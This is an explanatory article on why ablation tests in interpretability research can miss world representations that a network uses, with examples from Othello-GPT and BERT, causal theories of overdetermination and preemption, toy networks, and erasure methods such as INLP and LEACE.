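# Redundant encodings and self-repair: how ablation tests miss world representations that a network uses

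## What an ablation test of a world representation measures

A neural network trained to continue sequences can learn to represent whatever produced them. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves from a board game may encode the current position in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An encoding like this is called a world representation. Researchers who find one usually want to know whether the network relies on it. They commonly test this by ablation, which means replacing the representation with a value that carries no information, running the network again, and measuring how much the output changes.

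A large change in the output after an ablation is fairly easy to interpret, but a null result, where the output barely changes, is harder. The network may never have used the representation. Or it may have used it, but the ablation had little effect because the same information was also encoded elsewhere (a redundant encoding) or because later parts of the network compensated for the loss (self-repair).

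### Othello-GPT

Much of the work on world representations uses Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs fill the centre squares at the start, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no such move loses the turn. Because a move can flip discs far from the square played, working out the position from a list of moves requires tracking the flips.

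Othello-GPT's only input is the list of moves in a game. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. It was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without being shown the board, told the rules or rewarded for winning. Li and colleagues found that the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

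A stricter measure counts all the probability that the network puts on illegal moves, not just its first choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that this share grows during the game but reaches only 7.1%, near the end. A related network trained on championship games more often makes an illegal top prediction (5.17%), and most later studies use the version trained on random play.

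Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, with about 25 million parameters in eight layers. For each move in the list it keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it, in two stages:

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer has eight attention heads, which carry information between positions in the sequence, so the vector at move 20 can include information about move 7. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the vector into 60 logits, one score for each possible move, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

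Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the move's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

### What a probe finds

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, here the state of one square, from the network's activations. The network's weights stay fixed, and a simple program supplies the right answers by replaying the moves. A linear probe has one direction in the 512-dimensional space for each possible answer and picks the answer whose direction best fits the activation. Researchers like linear probes because these probes can do little computing of their own. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records a worry that a more complex probe may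 infer features that the network does not use.

Li and colleagues asked their probes whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates that never fell below 20%, while non-linear ones did well, so the board code looked non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes became almost perfect. Their accuracies, in per cent, at eight successive depths of the residual stream were:

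| Depth | Linear, mine/yours/empty | Linear, black/white/empty | Non-linear, black/white/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 74.8 | 88.6 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 74.9 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 75.0 | 96.3 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 75.0 | 97.5 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 74.9 | 98.3 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 74.8 | 98.7 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 |

The choice of labels matters this much, even though both sets describe the same board, because "black" means "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. To convert one set to the other, a probe has to take the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is, and no linear function computes an exclusive-or.

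Some of that accuracy doesn't require computing flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured the accuracy of a classifier that is given who placed each disc but never computes a flip. It gets 81% of squares right. The linear mine/yours/empty probe reaches 99% in the same re-test, closing 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. The linear black/white/empty probe, at 74%, is below the baseline. The player-relative code thus holds the result of the flips, which is the part of the board that takes real computation.

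Being able to read the board from a network's activations does not show that the network uses that encoding to choose its moves. Non-linear probes read the board from the activations of an untrained copy of Othello-GPT with about 74% accuracy, compared with 53% for always guessing "empty", yet that network's top move is nearly always illegal. The activations retain some information about the input moves, however the network processes them.

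A trained network can also carry information it doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%, about as well as in encoders trained on sentences of mixed tense. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the encoders started with, since accuracy fell to between 60 and 63% when those vectors were random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing, which later computation may never access.

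In the usual account of Othello-GPT, as summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its board state and then uses that state to predict legal moves. The second step is a causal claim, so a probe score of 99.6% is consistent with it but does not establish it.

### Removing the representation

The standard causal test starts from the probe. Take its direction for the property in question and scale it to length one; call it w. The activation x has a coordinate along that direction, w·x. Overwrite the coordinate with some value c and leave the rest of the vector alone:

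x′ = x + (c − w·x) w

After ablating a single coordinate, the test runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the intact network's. In Othello-GPT, one can take the N highest-scoring moves, where N is the number of legal moves, and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The same test works on a whole attention head or layer if one ablates its output vector instead of a single coordinate.

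Choosing c is awkward because a transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, so an ablation has to write something in. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three usual options. Zero ablation writes 0, mean ablation writes the average over many inputs, and resample ablation writes the value from another input drawn at random. All three replacements are statistically independent of the current input, so they carry no information about this particular game to later layers.

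Zero ablation and mean ablation are still different interventions. Suppose the coordinate varies between 3 and 5 across games, with an average of 4. Mean ablation moves it by at most 1. Zero ablation moves it by at least 3, to a value the later layers have never received. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes zero ablation as removing both the average and the variation around it, and mean ablation as removing only the variation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two as different doses along a single axis. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers it a principled choice mainly for units whose resting value is zero.

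The choice of replacement value can greatly change the result. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information the network needed, from spoofing, the harm the inserted value itself does when later layers treat it as a sign of some other input or as something incoherent. To isolate deletion as far as possible, they searched for the constant that hurts performance least. On a task where the language model GPT-2-small must complete a sentence with the right name, most of the damage measured by the usual methods was spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage of resampling and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation.

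A null result from a method that tends to exaggerate damage is often more trustworthy, but the inserted value can also push the output up and hide the damage. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found cases where zeroing a head raised the score of the correct next token even though the head had been supporting that token. A null result that holds under only one kind of replacement is therefore weak evidence.

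A board square is also hard to ablate because it has no obvious neutral value. "Empty" is one of its three possible states, and it affects which moves are legal, since a disc can only be placed on an empty square. When Nanda and colleagues "erase" a disc, they push the residual stream towards the "empty" direction. This is an edit rather than a removal, because it replaces one definite state with another, just as flipping the disc from "yours" to "mine" does. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the same method, adding a multiple of the probe's vector for the new state. An edit should shift the network's predictions to a specific new set of legal moves, and edits to Othello-GPT's board state do shift them accordingly. A removal should only make the network worse at whatever depended on the square.

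The usual replacements have the same problem. Squares are empty in about 53% of positions, so an average over all positions leans towards "empty". Resampling inserts the square's state from another game, which is a random edit and often no edit at all. If the occupied squares split evenly between the players, the inserted state matches the original about 39% of the time (0.53² + 2 × 0.235²). Averaging over all resampled cases, including these matches, therefore dilutes the measured effect of resampling a single square, even if the network depends on that square completely.

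### Direct and total effect

The change in output after an ablation also depends on whether the rest of the network can change in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguish two effects in *The Hydra Effect*. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when all later components can change too. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component acts on it only through the residual stream, with every other component held at its value in the intact run. The direct effect of a transformer head is easy to compute because, once the final normalisation is also held fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from all components.

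Rushing and Nanda give the example of an attention head that has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but whose ablation lowers that logit by only 0.2. If the logit is 6.0 in the intact network, removing the head while holding everything after it fixed lowers the logit to 5.5. Removing the head and letting later components respond lowers it only to 5.8. The later components restore the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair.

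The direct effect of ablating a world representation is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the network uses it. If a board code in the middle layers matters, it is because later layers read it to work out which moves are legal, and it need not push any logit itself. Such components are common. In the seven-billion-parameter language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. An ablation test of a world representation therefore has to measure the total effect, which includes whatever the later layers do to offset the loss. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found that edits had to cover enough layers before the predicted moves changed. They suggested that either information from earlier layers was still getting through or the network was repairing itself.

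McGrath and colleagues also describe a toy network in which self-repair fully compensates for an ablation. An input u reaches the output y by two routes, x and f, so that y = x + f. Normally x equals u. The second route, f, gives 0 as long as x equals u, and gives u otherwise. In the intact network, x therefore supplies the whole output. When x is set to 0, f gives u, so y is still u and the total effect of the ablation is exactly zero.

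In a second network, f always equals u and y equals f, while x also equals u but feeds into nothing. A probe reads u from x perfectly in both networks. Ablating x changes neither network's output, although the first network relied entirely on x before the ablation and the second never used it.

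## What "used" means when there is more than one sufficient cause

Ablation tests rely on the assumption that removing a cause changes the outcome, which is false in the first of McGrath and colleagues' toy networks. Philosophers have worked on the same problem for half a century, and their distinctions are useful for networks too.

### The counterfactual test and the cases that defeat it

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known version of the test in 1973. An event e causally depends on an event c if e would happen given c and would not happen without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that when both events happened, only the second condition needs checking. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, since e would not have occurred but for c. An ablation runs the same test on a network, with the removed part as c.

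Passing the but-for test is good evidence that something is a cause, but failing it is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a real cause can fail the test in two ways.

In overdetermination, two causes both act and either would have been enough to produce the effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it, so by the but-for test neither of them broke the bottle.

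The other is preemption, where one cause acts and a second would have acted only if the first had failed. Suppose two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B sees this and does not fire. If A had not fired, B would have, so the death does not depend on A's decision, even though A's bullet caused it.

Lewis handled the assassin case by looking for a chain of dependence. The death depends on A's bullet in mid-air, because by then B has already stood down, and the bullet depends on A having taken aim. Each link passes the but-for test, so A counts as a cause and B does not. This fails if the backup stands down too late. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives just before Billy's. Removing Suzy's rock at any point in its flight would not have saved the bottle, so there is no chain of dependence. Lewis thought people had no clear judgement about plain overdetermination and that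 it was a poor test for any theory.

Mueller gives another reason not to rely on chains of dependence in neural networks. The last link often doesn't depend on the first, even when each link depends on the one before it. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a neuron can strongly affect a second neuron, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output.

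### Why interpretability methods miss causes

Mueller mainly argues that interpretability research has inherited Lewis's test and its blind spots. Researchers usually alter one component at a time and keep the ones that change the output when altered. But redundancy is common in trained networks, which often lose little performance when pruned or distilled into smaller ones. Suppose either of two neurons can by itself push a third close to its maximum. The third is barely more active with both than with one, so removing either neuron alone has very little effect, and a search over single neurons discards both.

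Mueller's example of preemption is backup heads, attention heads in GPT-2 that take over when others are removed. Mueller expects an ablation to find the active component and miss the backup, which is right if the backup restores only part of the output. If the backup restores all of it, the ablation misses the active component too.

Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes to keep the search tractable, because the missed causes may not be a random sample. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss those kinds. It doesn't help much that effects in networks are a matter of degree, because researchers usually set a threshold and treat any effect below it as no effect.

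When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push the output in the same direction usually add up, so removing one measurably changes the output. Later work has come closer. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined language-model units whose firing tracks the difference between function words and content words. Ablating one such unit changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability). The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had spread the feature over many units. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) connects overdetermination to the puzzle of why automated searches find structurally different circuits for the same computation. If several pathways can each do the job, a search that prunes greedily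 must keep only one, and small differences in the input data can determine which.

### Testing while other variables are held fixed

The most influential repair comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They describe a situation by variables and equations, and apply the but-for test while holding some of the other variables fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version. A setting X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

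1. X = x and φ both really happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, and another value x′ for X, such that changing X to x′ prevents φ while W stays at its actual values w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. X can be a group of variables, and the minimality condition excludes any that aren't needed. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

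When Suzy's rock arrives first, the definition gives the expected answer. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) states a similar rule for diagrams of simple on-off neurons. Under this rule, we switch off the neuron under test but keep blocked whatever it was blocking.

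Overdetermination gives a different result. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would burn it down. Holding the match at its actual value doesn't make the fire depend on the lightning, because the match is enough to start it. Preventing the fire requires changing both, so Halpern's 2015 definition makes the pair the cause, and the lightning only "part of a cause". The earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions also allowed W to take values it never had. If the match is set to "not dropped", the fire depends on the lightning, so under those definitions the lightning is a cause by itself.

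Both ideas correspond to experiments on a network. Holding W at its actual values is called freezing, and measuring a direct effect means freezing every later component. Supposing the match away corresponds to joint ablation, which removes another component as well to test whether the representation then matters.

### Five toy networks with the same output

Mueller recommends building toy models that have these patterns by design, and a few units are enough to show what each experiment can detect. The five networks below all receive the same input, for which some fact about the world holds, so the correct encoding of that fact is 1. Removing a unit means setting it to 0. Each network outputs y = 4 when intact.

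- **Unused variable.** y = 4a, with a = 1. A second unit c also equals 1, but nothing reads it. The test is on c.
- **Two standing copies.** y = 4·min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. The test is on a.
- **Dormant backup.** y = 4(a + b), with a = 1 and b = max(0, 1 − a). While a is present, b is 0.
- **Restored state.** An early layer computes a from the input history h, so a = h = 1. A later layer reads the history again, r = h, and combines the two: s = max(a, r), and y = 4s.
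- **Opposing unit.** y = 4a + n + 3, with a = 1 and n = −3a. The unit n cancels most of what a adds.

The table gives the output after each intervention. The "partner" is a in the first network, b in the second and third, r in the fourth, and n in the fifth. Freezing applies to the partner in every network except the first, where no later unit reads c.

| Network | Intact | Tested unit removed | Removed, partner frozen | Both removed | Partner alone removed |
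|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused variable (c) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Two standing copies (a) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dormant backup (a) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Restored state (a) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Opposing unit (a) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Only c is unused, but single removal has no effect at all in four of the networks. In the fifth it causes a modest drop, which a researcher with a strict threshold might also count as no effect.

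With freezing, ablation changes the output in the cases of the dormant backup and the opposing unit. When b is held at 0, nothing replaces a, and the output falls to 0. When n is held at −3, it still cancels a contribution that has been removed, and the output again falls to 0. But freezing does not help with standing copies, because b is already 1 in the intact run and holding it there leaves a complete copy in place.

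Removing both copies does show that the network uses them, provided one compares the result with removing the partner alone. With standing copies, removing b causes no loss as long as a remains, and the output collapses only when both are gone. In the unused-variable network, removing a and c together also takes the output to 0, but so does removing a alone, so c adds nothing. Halpern's minimality condition excludes the sneeze by the same comparison.

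The restored state gives the same row of numbers as the standing copies, but the second copy does not exist yet at the ablated layer, so a researcher could remove every trace of the state there and still see no change. Freezing can also mislead. If one freezes s instead of r, the output stays at 4 whatever happens to a, because s is the only route from a to the output. If the later layer read the history only when a was missing, so that r = max(0, h − a) and s = a + r, the network would contain a dormant backup, and freezing r would reveal it.

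*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a comparable pair of experiments on mice by Li and colleagues (2016, a different team from Othello-GPT's). Neurons in both halves of a motor planning area are active before a movement, and their activity predicts which movement will follow. Briefly silencing one half disrupted its activity, which recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When the researchers silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay period. Silencing one half alone could not have established that either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

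The toy networks also help interpret joint ablation results in larger networks. With standing copies, removing a or b alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 4, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports joint effects smaller than the sum in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in cells. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the summed effect of ablating each alone, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but a ratio below 1 can also arise when features work in series, since removing either one already breaks the chain. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that one feature could replace another.

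### Difficulties with the remedy

In the table, freezing misses the standing copies, but this depends on how finely one divides up the network. Real networks have no min operation, and might build one from two rectified units, which pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise:

p = max(0, a + b), q = max(0, a + b − 1), y = 4(p − q)

In the intact run, p = 2 and q = 1, so y = 4. Removing a changes p to 1 and q to 0, but y is still 4. If q is frozen at 1 when a is removed, y falls to 0, so freezing now reveals a copy that it did not reveal before. Freezing both p and q returns y to 4. The function from a and b to y is the same throughout.

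Halpern describes the same effect in the forest fire example. Adding variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both" changes the lightning from part of a cause to a cause. Halpern considers this a strength of the definition, because including those variables means we care how the fire came about. For someone testing a network, a result obtained by freezing parts of it is therefore incomplete without a list of what was frozen.

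The opposing unit raises a different problem. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If the poison is held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under all the Halpern-Pearl definitions. Most people would disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Unit a is similar. Under freezing, it appears to supply all 4 units of output, but 3 of those only offset a cancellation that a itself triggers, so its net contribution is 1.

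Halpern responds by discounting scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as one in which an assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote in it. A frozen network is often abnormal in this sense, because it combines activations that no input would produce together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still dispute over whether "normal" can be defined well enough to settle such cases.

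Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives one considers. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which one dose of poison is lethal. Jane gives Bob half a dose, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given nothing, then Julie alone is the cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of the cause, even though the actual events are the same. In an ablation, the replacement values are the alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives an extreme case from language models, where zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons".

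Searching for causes can also take a lot of computation. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Othello-GPT's 64 attention heads form only 2,016 pairs but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets. Mueller notes that in cases of preemption, one can remove a known component and look for others that have started to matter. Overdetermination provides no such lead, so Mueller suggests inserting activations as well as removing them. On an input where the fact is false, both standing copies are 0 and so is y. Setting a to 1 raises y to 4, even if the tester doesn't know about b, while setting c to 1 in the unused-variable network has no effect. This shows that a can drive the output, but not that it did so in any particular run.

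### Three questions about use

Asking whether a network "uses" a representation can mean at least three things, and one representation can get different answers to each.

**Did it produce the output in the intact run?** In the dormant-backup network, a clearly did, since b was silent. For the standing copies there is no agreed answer. Under Halpern's 2015 definition each copy is part of a cause, under the earlier definitions each is a cause, and Lewis would have declined to give an answer. Dyrkolbotn sensibly proposes requiring proof of preemption, so that a candidate counts as a contributor unless some other variable shows that something blocked it. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, which proves that his throw was preempted. Nothing similar shows that either standing copy was blocked, so both would count as contributors.

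Whether a network used a representation is a question about a single run. Halpern distinguishes actual causes, such as the faulty brakes that caused a particular accident, from general causes, such as smoking as a cause of cancer. A network may rely on one copy of the board in some games and another copy in others, and an average over thousands of games will not show which copy it used in each.

**Is it necessary?** The right test is to remove the component alone and leave the rest of the network free to respond. By this test, *a* is not necessary in the networks with standing copies, a dormant backup or a restored state. In the opposing-unit network, *a* is necessary for a quarter of the output. A null result from an ordinary ablation is direct evidence that a component is not necessary for the inputs and replacement values tested, but it doesn't settle the other two questions.

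**Would the network use it if something else failed?** The dormant backup b contributes nothing to the intact run and isn't necessary, but if a is removed, b produces the same output by itself. On intact runs b is always 0, so measurements on those runs can't distinguish it from a dead unit. An explanation of how the network chose its move in an ordinary game can leave b out, but anyone trying to delete the information from the network has to remove b as well as a.

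## Checking that every copy within a layer was removed

A null result is evidence that a network doesn't use a representation only if the ablation removed that representation. In the toy network with two standing copies, removing a left b in place, and the output stayed at 4. A copy can also survive within a single activation vector, because the direction a probe finds may differ from the one the network uses. The easiest check after a null result is therefore to train a new probe on the ablated activations and see whether the information is still there.

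### How a probe can miss a copy

Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream, x₁ and x₂, both equal s, which is +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A linear probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals s whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. All such probes are equally accurate, so training may end on the weights (0, 1). Projecting out that direction sets x₂ to 0 and leaves x₁ unchanged. If later layers read only x₁, the output doesn't change, even though the network depends entirely on s.

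Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) gave a clear early account of this problem in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*. In their example, an activation vector consists of two identical copies of some information. The probe uses one copy and the network uses the other, so the causal test returns what they call a "false negative".

Real copies are noisy, so the standard ablation, which projects out a probe's own direction, can leave information that a new linear probe can find, even when the first probe used both copies. Let x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂, where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian noise with variances 1 and 4. The best linear probe has weights (4, 1), giving the cleaner copy four times the weight, and gets 87% of cases right. After that direction is projected out, a new probe still gets 65% right, compared with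 50% for guessing, because the remaining coordinate, (4x₂ − x₁)/√17, contains 3s/√17.

### Dropout probes and a reversed null result

Tucker and colleagues studied syntax in BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Syntax is the way the words of a sentence group together. In "the girl saw the boy with the telescope", either child may have the telescope, depending on the grouping. Three of the same researchers had earlier trained probes to read a sentence's parse from BERT's activations, then changed the activations until the probe's output was a different parse. This altered the predictions of the original BERT, but not those of a version fine-tuned to answer questions. Either the fine-tuned model had stopped using syntax, or the probes had learned to read a copy of the syntactic information that the model didn't use.

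To see whether there were copies, Tucker and colleagues estimated mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They took the 768 activations for each word at layer 4, split them into two halves of 384, and asked how much each half revealed about the word's depth in the parse tree. If the two halves shared nothing about depth, their separate amounts could not add up to more than the amount in the whole. The estimates, in nats, were:

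| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Either half of the vector alone carries most of the information in the whole. In the question-answering model, the halves add up to 5.5 nats, compared with 2.8 for the whole vector, so they share at least 2.7 nats. These estimates are inexact because they are lower bounds that a small neural network learns to maximise, but they varied by less than 0.2 nats over five runs.

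The remedy was the dropout probe, which has a random fraction of its inputs set to 0 during training, with a different selection in every batch. A probe that relied on x₂ alone would fail whenever x₂ was set to 0, so training spreads the probe's weights over every informative coordinate. Tucker and colleagues then switched the dropout off and used the probe's gradient to change the activations, which now altered every copy the probe had learned to use.

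They tested the question-answering model on 256 ambiguous prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" With ordinary probes, changing the parse had a small or erratic effect on the answers. With 40% dropout, the effect was much larger and went in the direction the new parse implied, so the earlier null result was a false negative. The effects were weaker on two other sets of prompts, but on all three sets every nonzero dropout rate worked better than no dropout.

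Undertraining, as well as redundancy, partly explains the ordinary probes' original results. Some of these probes showed a small effect once Tucker and colleagues trained them for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Better parsing doesn't explain the gain from dropout, since dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing. Changing the activations at layer 4 to match the correct parse also raised the model's score on 288 harder questions, which suggests that the model uses syntax.

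Some null results remained even with dropout probes. In two models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing the parse never moved the predicted probabilities by more than 1%, at any dropout rate. On every test prompt, both models answered that the second sentence followed from the first. We would expect this if the models ignored syntax, but a small internal effect can also be hard to detect when the output is very confident.

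### Many units, one direction

The mutual-information test shows that information is spread over many coordinates, but not that it lies in more than one direction. Suppose the activations equal s·d plus noise, where d is a single direction with nonzero components in all 768 coordinates. Both halves of the vector then carry s, so the measured overlap is large, even though projecting out d removes s completely.

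This difference matters most for single-neuron ablations. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, removing a single unit that separates function words from content words had almost no effect. But removing the function/content direction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. If fifty units each add a fiftieth of the signal along d, deleting one of them removes 2% of it, while projecting out d removes all of it.

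The ratios show that these directions matter far more than a typical one, but not that the loss is large, because a random direction in a space of several hundred dimensions usually carries very little. The location of the damage is better evidence. Removing the function/content direction did 1.6 times as much damage at function words as elsewhere, and the corresponding ratio for the sentence-boundary direction was 4.2.

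### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Projecting out one direction deals with any number of units that write along it. Copies in different directions need a procedure that goes on looking. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
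2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that have no effect on its output.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.

The successive projections combine into a single matrix, which *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes as P = I − (R₀ + … + Rₙ), where each R projects onto the directions that one classifier used. In the noisy example above, a probe still reaches 65% accuracy after the first pass. The second pass removes the remaining coordinate, and with it all other information in that two-dimensional space.

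Amnesic probing then passes the altered activations to the rest of the network and measures how much performance drops. Elazar and colleagues did this at BERT's last layer, where each activation vector has 768 dimensions and the intact model identified 94% of words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
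|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The first row is nearly useless, because almost nothing works once 738 of 768 directions are gone. The last two rows are null results. A probe could detect where phrases started with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did no harm. These null results are more reliable than one from a single projection, because INLP continued until no linear classifier could find the boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used the boundaries in earlier layers.

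INLP removes more than it needs to. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output over a class is its output at the class's mean, and replacing the outputs for a class with their average never increases the error under the usual (convex) measures. If all the means are equal, this average is the same for every class, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

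To erase a property linearly, then, it is enough to bring the class means together. The means of k classes differ in at most k − 1 directions, so this can take very few dimensions. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does it with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations:

1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance of the activations, and their covariance with the labels.
2. Subtract μ and multiply by a matrix W that whitens the activations, giving them equal variance in every direction.
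3. Find the part of the whitened vector that lies in the subspace where the class means differ, using a projection Q.
4. Undo the whitening and subtract this part from the original activation.

In one line, r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ), where W⁺ reverses the whitening.

In the noisy example, LEACE subtracts the probe's estimate of s, (4x₁ + x₂)/5, from both coordinates. This leaves (x₁ − x₂)/5 and −4(x₁ − x₂)/5, where s cancels. Projecting out the probe's direction fails because it subtracts four times as much from x₁ as from x₂, although both contain the same amount of s. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. There is little reason to expect a residual stream to meet those conditions.

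The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a new classifier still did better than guessing the most common tag. INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its greatest at layer 11. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) also found that LEACE and mean projection were more precise than INLP. Mean projection is a simpler method that removes the directions joining the class means. LEACE is the better default for checking a null result because its guarantee doesn't depend on when training stops. The guarantee applies only to the distribution of inputs used to compute the means and covariances, so the check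 needs fresh games or sentences from that distribution.

### Why a nonlinear copy survives

Two classes can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a coordinate is +1 or −1 when a square is empty and +3 or −3 when it is occupied, with each sign equally likely. Both classes average 0, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged and linear probes don't detect occupancy. But the absolute value separates the classes, and the next MLP in a transformer could easily compute it with two rectified units. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests erasure methods against nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones.

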